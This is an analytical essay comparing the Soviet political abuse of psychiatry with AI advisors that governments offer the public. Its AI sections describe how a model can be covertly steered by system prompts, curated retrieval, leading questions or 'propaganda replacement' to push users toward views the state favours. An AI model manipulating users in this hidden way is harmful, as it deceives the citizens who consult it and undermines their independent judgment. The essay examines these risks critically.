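# What the political abuse of psychiatry teaches about persuasive AI provided by governments

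## Psychiatric power, government AI advisors and the reason to compare them

Political abuse of psychiatry means using psychiatric diagnosis, detention or treatment to obstruct people's rights for political reasons. This definition follows *Ending political abuse of psychiatry* (van Voren, 2016), which draws on 35 years of research and campaigning against the practice. The Soviet Union practised such abuse most systematically. From the 1960s to the 1980s, its doctors declared critics of the state mentally ill and its hospitals held them, in some cases for years.

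A government AI advisor is a conversational AI system for the public that a state runs, commissions or funds. People may first ask it about tax or a benefit claim, then about their health, their family or the news. Several governments now offer such advisors, and experiments show that conversation with an AI system can change what people believe and do.

People turn to a psychiatrist or a public advice service because they need help, and they expect to find more knowledge there than they have themselves. That expectation gives the institution an opening to judge their beliefs and change them. If the state funds the institution and sets its rules, the institution also answers to the state. Soviet psychiatry tried to change minds as well as confine people. *Practicing Psychiatry for Political Purposes* (Mitrokhin, 2007), a set of notes from KGB files, reports that the authorities kept Eugene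 Nikolaev and Vladimir Borisov in psychiatric hospitals for "incorrect political beliefs", and that Nikolaev later wrote a book about the methods doctors had used to alter his views.

Therapeutic authority is the power to decide what is good for a person's mind and to act on it in the name of care. The law gives that power to psychiatrists but not to chatbots, yet people have long been willing to treat machines as therapists. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by rephrasing users' sentences as questions. Weizenbaum worried that people would hold personal, therapeutic conversations with what they knew was a machine, as Drayson (2025) recounts in *The Silicon Shrink*. By August 2025 psychotherapy had become the most common reason for using AI, according to the psychiatrist Frances (2025) in *Warning*.

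Chatbots used for therapy seem to take on some of a therapist's authority. *Evaluating an LLM-Powered Chatbot for Cognitive Restructuring* (2025) gathered mental health professionals' views on a chatbot that helps people question negative thoughts. The professionals objected to its leading questions, definitive praise and readiness to give advice, which could widen the power gap between chatbot and user. In ordinary therapy, clients may follow advice simply because it comes from their therapist. These are clinical judgements about one chatbot, and they don't show how far users would comply.

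### Why psychiatry is open to abuse

Doctors in most specialties can check a diagnosis with blood work, a scan or a biopsy, but psychiatrists mostly cannot. KFF Health News' *Psychiatrists’ Use of Biomarkers Could Open a New Window* reports that psychiatrists have historically worked from outward symptoms, and that decades of research into biological markers of mental illness have produced little that a clinic can use. Amanda Miller, a neuroscientist in that account, saw several psychiatrists for depression and tried six drugs in two years without success. Then her primary care doctor noticed an autoimmune marker in her blood. A specialist diagnosed lupus and prescribed a steroid, and the depression lifted soon afterwards. Miller suspects that inflammation had contributed to it but cannot be sure.

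The profession hopes to change this. The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) proposes a process for bringing biological findings into the association's diagnostic manual, which clinicians and insurers use, but the process is still only a plan.

A psychiatric diagnosis can be correct without a laboratory test, but an outsider who doubts it can only ask another psychiatrist to examine the patient. A state that decides who may examine patients, and which theory of mental illness those examiners must hold, can therefore make the second opinion agree with the first. The Soviet state had this kind of control over psychiatry, and according to van Voren it permitted only one school of thought from 1950.

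A patient's denial is also a poor check on a diagnosis, because people in a psychotic state often do not recognise that they are ill. This becomes dangerous when politics influences the diagnostic criteria. Appelbaum (2001), in *Abuses of Law and Psychiatry in China*, cites a prominent Chinese forensic psychiatrist who saw a missing instinct of self-preservation in people who posted "reactionary" letters openly and signed their real names. By that reasoning, people who protested openly would seem less healthy than those who hid.

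A patient's agreement with the doctor also proves little. Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, describes a man convicted of sexual assault who explains his distorted thinking and the harm to his victim well enough to meet every treatment criterion for insight, while the conditions for another offence remain in place. When neither objection nor agreement counts for much, the judgement rests almost entirely with the examiner.

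The law gives that judgement force through involuntary commitment, the power to hold a person in a psychiatric hospital, and often to treat them there, against their will. Most countries allow it in some form, typically when a person has a mental disorder and is at risk of coming to harm or causing it. A psychiatrist usually diagnoses the disorder and provides much of the evidence of risk. *How to Avoid Becoming an Agent of Social Control*, by a psychiatrist working under such laws, explains that psychiatrists in most US states can force people into hospital under specific conditions. Washington State is an exception, and someone else makes the decision there. The power has a humane purpose, since some people would die without it, but it also suits a government that wants someone out of the way. Van Voren points out that a prison sentence normally has a term, whereas a hospital stay can last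 as long as the patient's views remain inconvenient.

A diagnosis also spares the authorities from answering a dissident's argument, because they can attribute it to a sick mind, and it lets a regime go on claiming that it has no real opposition. Appelbaum adds that hospitals looked gentler than labour camps and made dissidents seem unworthy of support from abroad. Bonnie (2002) argues in *Political Abuse of Psychiatry in the Soviet Union and in China* that the deception is part of what makes the practice so pernicious, because doctors who take part betray the trust on which their work depends.

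These weaknesses exist in democracies as well. *In the shadow of the parades*, a study of psychiatry in East Germany, describes a double mandate that psychiatry has under any political system, to treat the sick and to help keep public order. How much weight the second task gets depends on those in power and on how the professionals respond. East Germany was a dictatorship and a Soviet ally, and its psychiatry had all the features described above, yet historians have found no evidence that it used psychiatry systematically against political opponents. They have found smaller abuses, including medically unjustified admissions and curbs on patients' leave around public events. Untestable diagnoses and the power to detain therefore make political abuse possible but are not enough to cause it.

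### How a language model arrives at an answer

A government AI advisor usually runs on a large language model, a program that writes text piece by piece by estimating what is likely to come next. Four things shape what it writes.

The developer first trains the model on large amounts of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next piece of text well. Ward's *LLMs, Creativity, and Experience* compares the model's output at this stage to a phone's guesses at the next word of a message. Post-training turns that predictor into something that answers questions. People or other AI systems judge sample answers, sometimes against a written list of principles, and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer. Fukui's political point is that these techniques make a model's output conform to values its designers have defined.

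The other two influences apply when someone uses the model. The system prompt is the operator's standing instructions to the model, which users normally do not see. Retrieval means fetching documents when a user asks a question so that the model can answer from them.

Suppose a tenant asks a city's advisor whether a landlord may raise the rent in the middle of a lease. The software searches a collection of documents chosen by the city, finds two passages in a housing leaflet and gives them to the model with the question and the system prompt. The model writes a reply based on these, in a tone that post-training has made polite and confident. If the collection leaves out the tenants' union's guide, or the system prompt tells the model to recommend the city's mediation service before the courts, the reply will read just as smoothly, and the tenant won't see the choices that shaped it.

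### Informing, persuading and manipulating

Influencing a person's beliefs is not always abuse. A doctor, for example, should talk a patient out of a dangerous diet. Three activities need to be distinguished, and an example set at a pharmacy counter shows how they differ.

Suppose a customer asks a pharmacist about the flu vaccine. The pharmacist informs the customer by explaining what the vaccine protects against, how well it works and what side effects to expect, so that the customer can make up their own mind. If the pharmacist adds, "You live with your mother and she is over eighty, so I think you should have it", the pharmacist is persuading, because they want a particular outcome and give a reason for it that the customer can see and reject. A pharmacist who claims that only two doses are left, when the refrigerator in the back room is full, is manipulating the customer with a method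 that works only as long as the customer does not know about it.

A lie is the simplest form of manipulation, and omission is harder to judge. A pharmacist who earns a bonus for each injection may mention only the benefits without saying anything untrue. Whether this is manipulation depends on whether the customer would have wanted to know about the side effects and the bonus, and on whether the pharmacist left them out to keep the customer from asking.

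Steering means shaping what an AI advisor says or leaves out so that users move towards a view or action the government favours. It can be open persuasion or manipulation. An advisor steers users openly when it tells them that the health ministry recommends a vaccine and gives the ministry's reasons. If it instead presents the ministry's preference as the neutral result of weighing the evidence, users have no cue to discount it.

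The distinction matters in law as well as in ethics. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025), on the United States, asks where voluntary exposure ends and state-sponsored coercion begins when a system is "designed to persuade rather than merely inform". People who open a government chatbot have chosen to consult it, but they have not obviously chosen to be the target of a campaign to persuade them.

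Therapy clients are more likely to keep an insight that they reach on their own, which is why the professionals who assessed the cognitive restructuring chatbot disliked its leading questions. A skilled persuader could exploit this by asking questions that lead users to a predetermined conclusion they think is their own, without having to state the government's view.

### Capture and open censorship

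A profession or institution is captured when it serves those in power while appearing to judge independently. Capture does not require everyone inside to be lying. Van Voren holds that the leaders of the dominant Moscow school cynically let the state use their profession for repression, while most Soviet psychiatrists, cut off from colleagues abroad, sincerely believed that opponents of the regime were ill. *Politicization of psychiatry and the improvement of ethical standards in the 1970s* objects to the word "abuse" because it suggests that politicians used medicine as a tool, when psychiatrists themselves took an active part. The objection is fair, and "capture" leaves room for it, since a captured profession may have helped bring about its own capture. In Psychiatric News' *Rift Changed U.S. Psychiatry*, Bonnie, a law professor, said that the Soviet experience showed the importance of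 medicine's ethical autonomy, which capture removes.

Capture is harder to notice than open censorship. A reader who finds a web page blocked or a book missing from the library knows that someone has withheld something, and may look for it elsewhere. A captured psychiatrist still examines the patient and writes a report, and a captured advisor still answers the question, so nothing appears to be missing.

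Language models can produce either result. A model may decline to discuss a subject, which users can at least notice, or it may replace the real answer with another one. *Refusal Steering* (2025), a technical study of how models avoid sensitive topics, has a category for this called "propaganda replacement", in which the model praises leaders or institutions, sends the user to official sources as the only truth, or labels the question misinformation without addressing its substance. Praise for a leader in reply to a factual question is fairly easy to spot. Users would have much less reason to suspect an advisor that answers a thousand questions about parking permits well and slants its answer to one about a disputed election.

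Fukui tested whether the visibility of censorship matters to groups of AI agents. The agents, built on four commercial models, talked to one another while a filter removed some of what they wrote. The filter was identical in both conditions, but the agents could see the censorship in only one. In seven of eight combinations of model and language, an index of disturbed group behaviour was higher when the censorship was invisible. No people took part, so the experiment does not show how citizens would react to a captured advisor.

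### Earlier comparisons

No published work appears to compare the political abuse of psychiatry directly with the AI advisors that governments offer. The closest is by Fukui, a psychiatrist who has worked with offenders for two decades. Fukui argues that making language models safe resembles care that governs the people receiving it, and that this process can cause the kind of harm it is meant to prevent. But Fukui treats the model as the patient and hardly discusses the citizen who talks to it.

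Other works address related subjects. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026) compares algorithmic control with prisons and deliberately looks at interventions outside the state's immediate control, such as those of corporations. Daniel Oberhaus's book *The Silicon Shrink*, which Drayson reviews, warns that using AI to diagnose and treat mental disorders could lead to a "soft totalitarianism", and most of its examples come from technology companies. An article in Psychiatric Times (2026) starts from Edward Bernays, the founder of public relations, and treats chatbots as a new instrument of propaganda. Each of these works shares one element with the present subject, whether a psychiatrist's view of AI, institutional control or mass persuasion, but none discusses what the Soviet record implies for a government that gives its citizens an AI advisor.

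The comparison is therefore an argument by analogy, with no established literature behind it. Unlike a psychiatrist, an AI advisor cannot lock people up or inject them with drugs, and its users can stop using it. The analogy's value depends on whether a state can still use a helper's authority to change people's beliefs when the helper is software they are free to ignore, and on whether the safeguards against abuse carry over. Soviet psychiatry's leaders eventually had to deal with doctors who refused to sign false diagnoses and with foreign colleagues whose good opinion they wanted to keep. A language model has no conscience to appeal to and no foreign colleagues whose respect it wants to keep, so this kind of influence could carry over without those safeguards.

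## How disagreement became a symptom in Soviet psychiatry

In May 1959 Pravda, the newspaper of the Soviet Communist Party, printed a speech in which the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that mental disorder often caused crime, and that crime persisted under communism because some people still had such disorders. He added that some people might call for opposition to communism, and that "clearly the mental state of such people is not normal".

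*Psychiatry as a Tool of Repression Against Dissidents in the USSR* (van Voren, 2011) describes the belief behind treating disagreement as a symptom, which was that nobody could have a logical reason to oppose the best political system in the world. Illness therefore became the explanation for opposition. No number of opponents could disprove this belief, because each new one counted as another patient.

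Russian rulers had treated dissent as insanity before. *Political abuse of psychiatry in authoritarian systems* (2013) recounts that the philosopher Pyotr Chaadayev published an article on the backwardness of Russian society in 1836, and Tsar Nicholas I's government declared him insane and kept him under house arrest for a year. Van Voren sees that case as an easy way out for the authorities rather than part of a developed policy. Khrushchev's speech did not amount to an order to doctors, but van Voren dates the systematic use of psychiatric hospitals against dissidents to about the same time. By then Soviet psychiatry had a theory that doctors could use to diagnose dissent as mental illness.

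### An illness defined by its course

The theory came from Andrei Snezhnevsky, who headed the Institute of Psychiatry of the Soviet Academy of Medical Sciences from 1962 until he died in 1987. It concerned schizophrenia, an illness whose typical signs are delusions, hallucinations and disordered thinking. Many Western psychiatrists classified cases by their most prominent symptoms, but Snezhnevsky classified them by how the illness developed over a lifetime. In the periodic form, the patient recovered fully between attacks. In the mixed form, the patient recovered only partially. The continuous form had no periods of recovery and could advance quickly or slowly.

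Sluggish schizophrenia was the slowly progressing type of continuous schizophrenia. Doctors could diagnose it in a person with no psychotic symptoms, assuming that these would appear later.

Much of this reasoning was respectable. Stone (2002), in *Psychiatrists on the Side of the Angels*, points out that most psychiatrists now regard schizophrenia as a biological disorder with a genetic cause, and that on this view it may well remain when the symptoms improve. The trouble starts when a doctor assumes that the disorder can also be present before any symptoms appear, because a reserved or stubborn character may then be its first stage. If the patient never becomes psychotic, the doctor can still defend the diagnosis by saying that the illness is progressing slowly or that the treatment is holding it back.

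According to Snezhnevsky, people with sluggish schizophrenia could function almost normally in society. They might seem merely neurotic, or they might have paranoid symptoms, overrating their own importance and having grand ideas about reforming society while keeping some insight into their condition. Van Voren lists "reform delusions", "struggle for the truth" and "perseverance" among the recognised signs. Pessimism, poor social adaptation and conflict with the authorities were also signs, and were enough by themselves for a diagnosis of the variety "with few symptoms".

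Two Soviet psychiatrists defended the diagnosis in a newspaper interview in 1987. Marat Vartanyan said such a patient might be healthy in conversation, and even cleverer than the doctor, until someone raised the patient's favourite subject. He confirmed that hundreds of people with the diagnosis were in hospital. His colleague Andrei Mukhin said they were there for spreading "pathological reformist ideas" to the public. Within months the same newspaper quoted a 1985 manual from Snezhnevsky's school that listed an exceptional interest in philosophy, religion and art among the symptoms. The newspaper concluded that the diagnosis could fit any sane person.

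Anatoly Smulevich, one of the main researchers on sluggish schizophrenia, told an American delegation in March 1989 that 38.1% of all people with schizophrenia had this form (van Voren, 2021, *Mr Sluggish Schizophrenia*). He named "anti-Soviet thinking" among its symptoms and argued that all dissidents could qualify for the diagnosis. In discussing one man who had fought for freedom and written books about it, Smulevich objected that he had neglected the rest of his life.

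### One act as crime, symptom and diagnosis

In December 1969 S. Smorodinski, a KGB lieutenant-general, reported on mentally ill people in the Krasnodar region whom he considered dangerous to society. He included people who had tried to leave the country, were "fanatically" trying to meet foreigners, or wanted to found political parties. He thought it especially dangerous that one person had suggested a council to supervise the Politburo, the Party's highest body.

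A prosecutor could treat such a proposal as anti-Soviet agitation or as slander of the Soviet state, both offences under the Russian criminal code. A psychiatrist of the Moscow school would call the same proposal a reform delusion. If the person repeated it after a warning, that was perseverance, and repeated letters to officials who did not answer could be classed as a struggle for the truth. Arrest then became another symptom. Psychiatric News' *‘Hyperdiagnosis’ Found Pervasive* quotes a Soviet case in which doctors found that a patient had failed to adapt to society because of his "inability to live in society without being subjected to arrest for his behavior". The resulting diagnosis was then used to explain why anyone would commit the crime. The doctor needed no evidence beyond the political act and the state's response to it.

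In *Law and Psychiatry* (2001), the Ukrainian psychiatrist Semyon Gluzman writes that a totalitarian legislator sees dissent as a crime, while a psychiatrist with totalitarian training sees it as a manifestation of mental disorder. He also reviewed the publications of the Serbsky Institute, the Moscow centre for forensic psychiatry. One study advised an ordinary hospital for patients with delusions of reform who were not very active and whose behaviour did not match their words. Another patient, whose "social dangerousness" the doctors rated as extreme, was to go to a special psychiatric hospital, a prison-like institution run by the Ministry of Internal Affairs. By this standard, people who acted on their convictions were treated more harshly than people who only talked.

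### The World Health Organization's comparison

The World Health Organization's (WHO) International Pilot Study of Schizophrenia made it possible to compare the Moscow diagnosis with practice elsewhere. Research teams in nine countries, including the Soviet Union, used common procedures to study 1,202 patients and collected more than 1,600 items of information on each (Sartorius, Shapiro and colleagues, 1972, *WHO International Pilot Study of Schizophrenia*). Local psychiatrists diagnosed the patients, and a computer program also sorted every patient by the same rules.

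The preliminary results were reassuring because similar types of schizophrenia turned up in every country. Psychiatrists in Moscow evidently recognised the same core illness as their colleagues abroad. But when the researchers compared the two sets of diagnoses, they found that the program had moved schizophrenia cases from Moscow into non-psychotic categories far more often than cases from any other country, according to van Voren.

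The program's rules were themselves a convention, so the result measures how far Moscow's diagnoses were from a shared standard, not who was right about a particular patient. The WHO was studying schizophrenia, not repression, so its results aren't direct evidence about dissidents, but they do suggest that Moscow's definition of schizophrenia was broad for everyone. The Canadian researchers Harold Merskey and Bronislava Shafran found similar evidence in the leading Soviet psychiatric journal, where they read the articles on schizophrenia from two sample years, 37 from 1978 and 27 from 1983. Many patients whom doctors elsewhere would probably have called depressed, anxious or hypochondriac seemed likely to be diagnosed with slowly progressive schizophrenia under Snezhnevsky's system.

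Some people who knew the abuse firsthand doubt that the theory of sluggish schizophrenia mattered much. According to the magazine Distillations, the American psychiatrist William Carpenter worked on the WHO study and later interviewed former Soviet patients. He told Psychiatric News that the Soviet authorities did not need the diagnosis and "could have used any diagnostic manual, including DSM", the American one. At a Moscow press conference covered in *Reports of Psychiatry Abuse* (1987), the dissident Alexander Podrabinek, who wrote a book about Soviet psychiatry, called the abuse "the result of bad politics, not bad psychiatry" and said that doctors were also committing healthy people under other diagnoses.

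Abolishing the diagnosis of sluggish schizophrenia would not have stopped a determined state, but its breadth made abuse easier. To apply a narrow diagnosis to a healthy person, a doctor has to lie or be badly mistaken. Sluggish schizophrenia was so broad that a doctor could apply it to a healthy person by following the textbook, so the state could use many doctors who would not have lied.

### Why psychiatrists went along

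Soviet psychiatry once had competing schools. In 1950 the Academy of Sciences and the Academy of Medical Sciences met on Stalin's orders to make the theories of Ivan Pavlov, the physiologist known for his work on conditioned reflexes, official doctrine. A 1951 session applied the ruling to psychiatry. Its participants condemned three influential psychiatrists, V. A. Giliarovskii, M. O. Gurevich and A. S. Shmaryan, for anti-Marxist ideology and for following Western theories. All three admitted their "errors" and promised to follow Pavlov. The session's leaders called for a "New Soviet Psychiatry" that would explain mental disorders by the workings of the brain.

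The two sessions settled which theory psychiatrists would hold and showed what happened to those who held another. Prominent Soviet psychiatrists had publicly recanted their own dissenting views before the profession judged the dissent of others.

Snezhnevsky's group came to dominate Soviet psychiatry. He directed the Serbsky Institute from 1950 to 1951, became chief editor of the profession's main journal in 1951 and ran a department for the further training of doctors until 1961. These posts gave him influence over what psychiatrists learned and what they could publish. In the mid-1990s two psychiatrists from his research centre wrote an analysis of his career but asked colleagues not to publish it because they feared the consequences. They thought some school was bound to gain this position, because in Stalin's system one leader and one school dominated every field.

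The school's biological outlook affected how doctors saw patients. *In Two Minds about Soviet Psychiatry* (1989), a New Scientist article based on visits to Soviet hospitals, finds no logical reason why psychiatrists with a biological approach should treat people more harshly. In the Soviet Union, though, they tended to see patients as sick objects unfit to have a say in their treatment, which made it easier to detain dissidents.

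An informal hierarchy protected the school's diagnoses. Research institutes ranked highest, followed by university departments, big-city hospitals and local clinics. Lower institutions had to accept diagnoses from higher ones, and a clinic doctor who changed one was in effect attacking the institution above. Most doctors also lacked the information to form another view. Few Western journals reached the country, and many of those were kept in a closed section of the Lenin Library in Moscow that only a trusted elite could use. This made it hard for a psychiatrist in a provincial town to learn that colleagues abroad would have sent the same patient home.

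All psychiatrists worked for the state, since private practice did not exist. Researchers needed to show loyalty to keep their projects, and anyone who wanted promotion had to get on with Party officials. From 1971 new doctors swore the Oath of the Soviet Doctor, which in van Voren's reading made them ultimately responsible to the Communist Party rather than to medical ethics.

The pressure was often mild. One of the two anonymous psychiatrists recalled that the local Party office once called to ask for a patient's discharge to be delayed by two weeks, so that nothing would disturb a Communist celebration. The two wrote that such a request is hard to refuse. Anatoly Koryagin, who worked as a young psychiatrist in Siberia in the early 1960s, faced more direct pressure. Lawyers and interior ministry officers told him what illness a person had and called the examination a tedious formality.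 Koryagin refused to decide such cases alone and demanded a panel, but many colleagues gave way.

Open resistance was dangerous. Koryagin later spent six years in prison for examining victims of the abuse. Gluzman, who diagnosed a Soviet general as sane (obituary, Euromaidan Press, 2026), was also imprisoned. Most doctors had more ordinary things to lose. Van Voren opens his article with a Russian verse about a scholar of Galileo's time who was no more stupid than Galileo and knew that the earth turned, but had a family.

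### Did they believe the diagnosis?

A doctor who signed a diagnosis out of fear may or may not have believed it. Van Voren thinks that most Soviet psychiatrists did not realize psychiatry was being abused, but that their leaders did.

Van Voren's best evidence about the psychiatrists who signed the diagnoses comes from Ada Korotenko, a Ukrainian psychiatrist who took part in a study of sixty former victims in the mid-1990s. She found that former colleagues and even friends had signed the original diagnoses. When she compared the diagnoses with the people in front of her, she saw that the hospitals had held them for non-medical reasons, but also that she could have written the diagnoses herself. Van Voren also met a nurse who had looked after General Pyotr Grigorenko, the best-known dissident patient, in the early 1970s. She praised his intellect and manners, and apparently had never asked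 herself why such a man was in a psychiatric hospital.

Believing that dissidents were ill was also comfortable for psychiatrists. Many could not understand why somebody would give up a career and a family for an idea, and illness explained it. The belief let them avoid questions about their own conduct as well.

The evidence against the leaders is different. Yakov Landau of the Serbsky Institute said on Polish television in 2001 that the KGB had expected the institute to do as it asked, and that "we knew what they expected". Snezhnevsky took part in examinations of dissidents, so he could not claim that others had misused his ideas without his knowledge. Yet the two anonymous psychiatrists, who had watched him up close, did not think he had designed the repression. They described a gifted scientist who submitted to Party officials and looked away because leading his field required it.

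Richard Bonnie, the American law professor, puts less weight on individual motives. With Svetlana Polubinskaya, a Soviet colleague, he described the repression of dissidents as "only the most overt symptom of an authoritarian system of psychiatric care". In that system, the concept of mental disorder was stretched to cover all kinds of unorthodox thinking, and diagnosis was a way of exercising social power. *Coercive Psychiatry and Human Rights* likewise treats political cases as the most visible part of a wider system of psychiatric control, and Gluzman calls the cases involving the KGB the tip of an iceberg. The American delegation that visited in 1989 saw overdiagnosis well beyond schizophrenia. For example, doctors had treated "unitary activity", meaning strong commitment to a single cause such as political reform, as a sign of psychopathy.

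Alan Stone, a Harvard professor of law and psychiatry and a former president of the American Psychiatric Association, rejects much of the accepted history. He was replying to the human rights researcher Robin Munro, who had accused Chinese psychiatrists of copying Soviet practice. Stone accepts that there were isolated cases of political abuse in the Soviet Union, but he believes that Western critics exaggerated the rest, partly out of concern for Soviet Jews who wanted to emigrate. He also believes they wrongly condemned Snezhnevsky for ideas that Western psychiatry later adopted. He adds that the diagnosis, which he would translate as "latent" schizophrenia, existed long before doctors applied it to dissidents.

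Stone had examined Grigorenko in person. Both men saw that Soviet doctors had called the general grandiose and paranoid because of his open defiance, which had terrible consequences for him. Grigorenko told Stone that if American psychiatrists also thought that "the readiness to risk one's life is the evidence of mental illness", then he was probably a madman. Stone also cites Walter Reich, an earlier critic of Soviet psychiatry, who concluded in 1985 that in many and perhaps most cases both the KGB and the psychiatrists believed that the dissidents were ill. Stone argues that, if so, the charge of abuse has much less substance.

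Munro (2002), in *Political Psychiatry in Post-Mao China and its Origins in the Cultural Revolution*, left open whether some of the Chinese detainees were mentally ill, since only independent examinations could settle that. He argued that most of them should never have been arrested or forensically examined, because they had only expressed opinions. He also noted that psychiatrists with links to the security agencies had made most of the political diagnoses in the Soviet Union.

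### Weighing the evidence on sincerity

Stone's view of the theory is well supported. Sluggish schizophrenia appeared in Soviet textbooks before the campaign against dissidents began, and the WHO comparison suggests that Moscow psychiatrists applied a broad idea of schizophrenia to ordinary patients. Gluzman, who had no sympathy for the system, is surprised that Western colleagues paid the diagnosis so much attention. He thinks such concepts concealed attitudes that already existed.

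Secret documents also give Reich some support. In January 1970 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, sent Smorodinski's report to the Politburo with a note that the situation was similar elsewhere. In 1976 Soviet officers told their East German counterparts that half of the people arrested for anti-Soviet propaganda or slander were mentally ill. Neither document was meant for foreign critics, so the officials had less reason to pretend, although officials can get used to a euphemism and use it among themselves. Smulevich's candour in 1989 is perhaps stronger evidence. He gave "anti-Soviet thinking" as a symptom to American visitors who had come to ask about abuse, and he is unlikely to have done so if he knew the diagnosis was a fraud.

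However, the 50% figure is a problem for Stone. About one person in a hundred develops schizophrenia in their lifetime, according to Sartorius and colleagues. The Soviet officers were referring to mental illness in general, not just schizophrenia, and some disturbed people do take political risks that others avoid, but these two points don't come close to explaining a rate of 50%.

Other evidence is hard to reconcile with any kind of good faith. In 1971 Anatoly Potapov, the director of a psychiatric hospital in Tomsk, told his staff to expect a large number of patients between 4 and 7 November, around the anniversary of the Revolution. He said that they would have paranoid schizophrenia and that the hospital was to accept them all. This account comes from one person who attended the meeting, but if it is accurate, the diagnosis was chosen before the patients arrived. Koryagin examined seventeen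 victims and potential victims. He found that people charged with slandering the state usually stayed in hospital for about three years, and people charged with anti-Soviet agitation for seven or more, which were the maximum prison terms for those offences. His sample was small and not random, but there is no medical reason for hospital stays to match prison terms.

Van Voren's organisation held detailed records on more than a thousand victims of the abuse. In *The current situation in Soviet psychiatry regarding political abuses*, Reddaway (1989) told an American commission that Soviet journals had themselves begun to admit to decades of large-scale abuse.

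Van Voren's division between leaders who knew the patients were healthy and followers who believed the diagnoses therefore fits the evidence better, though not perfectly, than Stone's view that psychiatrists generally acted in good faith. Korotenko's testimony carries weight because it implicates her, whereas other psychiatrists had good reason to claim afterwards that they had believed the diagnoses. Landau's remark shows that he knew what the KGB wanted, but not that he knew the patients were healthy. It remains uncertain which group Snezhnevsky belonged to.

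Stone's conclusion does not follow even if he is right about most of the doctors. The abuse is political if its motive is political, and a political motive can shape the arrest, the choice of examiner or the textbook. A psychiatrist in Tashkent found Grigorenko sane, but the authorities then flew Grigorenko to Moscow, where the Serbsky Institute declared him ill. That process was political even if the Moscow panel sincerely believed its diagnosis.

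### Why sincere abuse is harder to detect

Psychiatric abuse is harder to detect when doctors believe their diagnoses than when they lie, because there is no order from above, falsified file or colleague with a bad conscience to find. Their notes are consistent, and they defend themselves with conviction when foreigners question them. Even the secret papers can read like ordinary health administration. Smorodinski complained that his region had 3,785 psychiatric beds while 11,000 to 12,000 people needed to be in hospital, and the Soviet five-year plan for 1971 to 1975 provided for 114 new psychiatric hospitals with 43,800 beds. These figures look like evidence of a shortage of care unless the reader knows whom the KGB had counted as ill.

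The same difficulty would arise with an AI advisor whose builders honestly took their government's view to be the neutral one.

Comparison with outside standards exposed the Soviet diagnoses. The WHO's program classified Moscow's patients by the same rules it used for eight other countries, and Korotenko went back to people her profession had already diagnosed. In 1989 Carpenter and three colleagues interviewed former patients who had been diagnosed with schizophrenia and other major mental illnesses, and the four judged that none had schizophrenia or any other psychotic illness. Carpenter best remembered a robust man in his fifties who had been in trouble with the government over politics. Carpenter said one could see a little grandiosity in him, but that he might also have made a career as a charismatic political leader.

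## From arrest to hospital, and the checks that failed

Soviet law gave the authorities two ways to hold someone in a psychiatric hospital (Human Rights Watch, *The Legacy of Psychiatric Abuse in the USSR*, 1990). On the civil route, relatives or the police had a person admitted to an ordinary hospital without a court hearing. On the criminal route, the authorities arrested someone for an offence, psychiatrists declared that person not responsible for it, and a court ordered compulsory treatment. Most of the well-documented dissidents entered hospital by the criminal route, although it had more safeguards. By law, defendants were supposed to have a psychiatrist of their choice, a lawyer, a right to appeal and a review every six months.

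### Arrest and the order for an examination

Security officers usually noticed a dissident before any doctor did. The typical charge was anti-Soviet agitation under Article 70 of the Russian criminal code or slander of the Soviet state under Article 190-1. *Psychiatric Hospitals, January-February 1971* (1971), from the dissidents' underground bulletin *A Chronicle of Current Events*, lists sixteen political prisoners in the special psychiatric hospital in Leningrad. Ten were manual workers, and ten had a diagnosis of schizophrenia. Three had tried to cross the border. Another, the architect Vladimir Popov, had drawn a bookplate for a friend's notebook of anti-communist writings.

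The investigator in charge of the case then ordered a psychiatric examination. In many countries the defence raises the question of insanity, but in the Soviet Union the prosecutor more often did so, according to Human Rights Watch. The code allowed an examination only if there was enough evidence that "precisely this person" had committed the dangerous act, so investigators had in effect decided guilt before any trial. They could also keep the examination secret from defendants whose condition made it "impossible" to tell them, which assumed the illness that the examination was supposed to establish.

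Defendants could formally choose a psychiatrist for the first examination and respond to an unfavourable opinion with their own list of experts. In practice, nobody offered them these options. They did not know when the examination would take place, and they could not look for experts from a cell, though few experts were independent anyway.

General Pyotr Grigorenko spent a month under examination at the Serbsky Institute in Moscow in 1964. In *Grigorenko on the SPH, December 1969*, Grigorenko (1969) recalls trying to predict what would happen to the eleven people in his department. He expected three of them, including himself, to go to a psychiatric hospital, because the investigators had found nothing against them and were unlikely to, rather than because of their state of mind. He was right about all three. The only man he thought mentally ill, though he was not a doctor, went to a labour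 camp.

### The Serbsky Institute

The Serbsky Institute, where most of these examinations took place, nominally belonged to the Ministry of Health. Grigorenko more than once saw Daniil Lunts, the professor in charge of his department, arrive in the uniform of a KGB colonel and then change into a white coat. Some people said the KGB controlled only the department for political cases. Grigorenko suspected its influence went further but could not establish the exact relationship between the KGB and the institute.

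He did see investigators and doctors working towards the same end. Yury Grimm was a crane driver who had handed out leaflets with a caricature of Khrushchev. His investigator and his doctor both told him to recant. The doctor bullied him more, describing how he would spend his life among "loonies" if he refused. Grimm recanted and got three years in a strict-regime camp. If recanting could save him from a finding of insanity, the finding had little to do with his health.

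The examinations could also be very short. A commission took half an hour to diagnose Vasily Chernyshov, the mathematics teacher whose notebook Popov had decorated, with chronic paranoid schizophrenia. As evidence, it cited his leaving university in 1962 and his suicide attempt in 1963, after an unhappy love affair, and claimed he had no motive for either. Chernyshov wrote that the university had expelled him for failing his exams, and that doctors who observed him for four days after the suicide attempt had found him healthy. He learned of his diagnosis and the court's decision six weeks late. Psychiatrists elsewhere were in no position to correct such a finding, because the Serbsky stood near the top of the profession's hierarchy.

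### A trial without the defendant

Virtually all the patients questioned by the American delegation that visited in 1989 said they had played no part in the proceedings that put them in hospital. Of those who answered questions about the details, all but one said the court had tried them in their absence, and all but one said they had never met a defence lawyer, though the court may have appointed one. Three had seen the investigators' report, and none had been shown the experts' findings. These are the patients' recollections, but Soviet law did not require defendants to attend. When the Americans criticised this, Soviet officials proposed to summon defendants if their "psychological condition permits this", which would have left the decision to the people who had declared them ill.

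Having a lawyer didn't help much. The code let defendants with "mental deficiencies" see a lawyer before trial, which it denied to most other people in detention, but the lawyer then had to argue against an expert report without the client in court to contradict it. A 1979 newspaper article in the New Zealand archive Papers Past describes the case of Valeria Makeyeva, a fifty-year-old Orthodox nun charged with making and selling prayer belts. The court barred her from her own trial, didn't answer her lawyer's objections, and sent her to the prison hospital in Kazan indefinitely.

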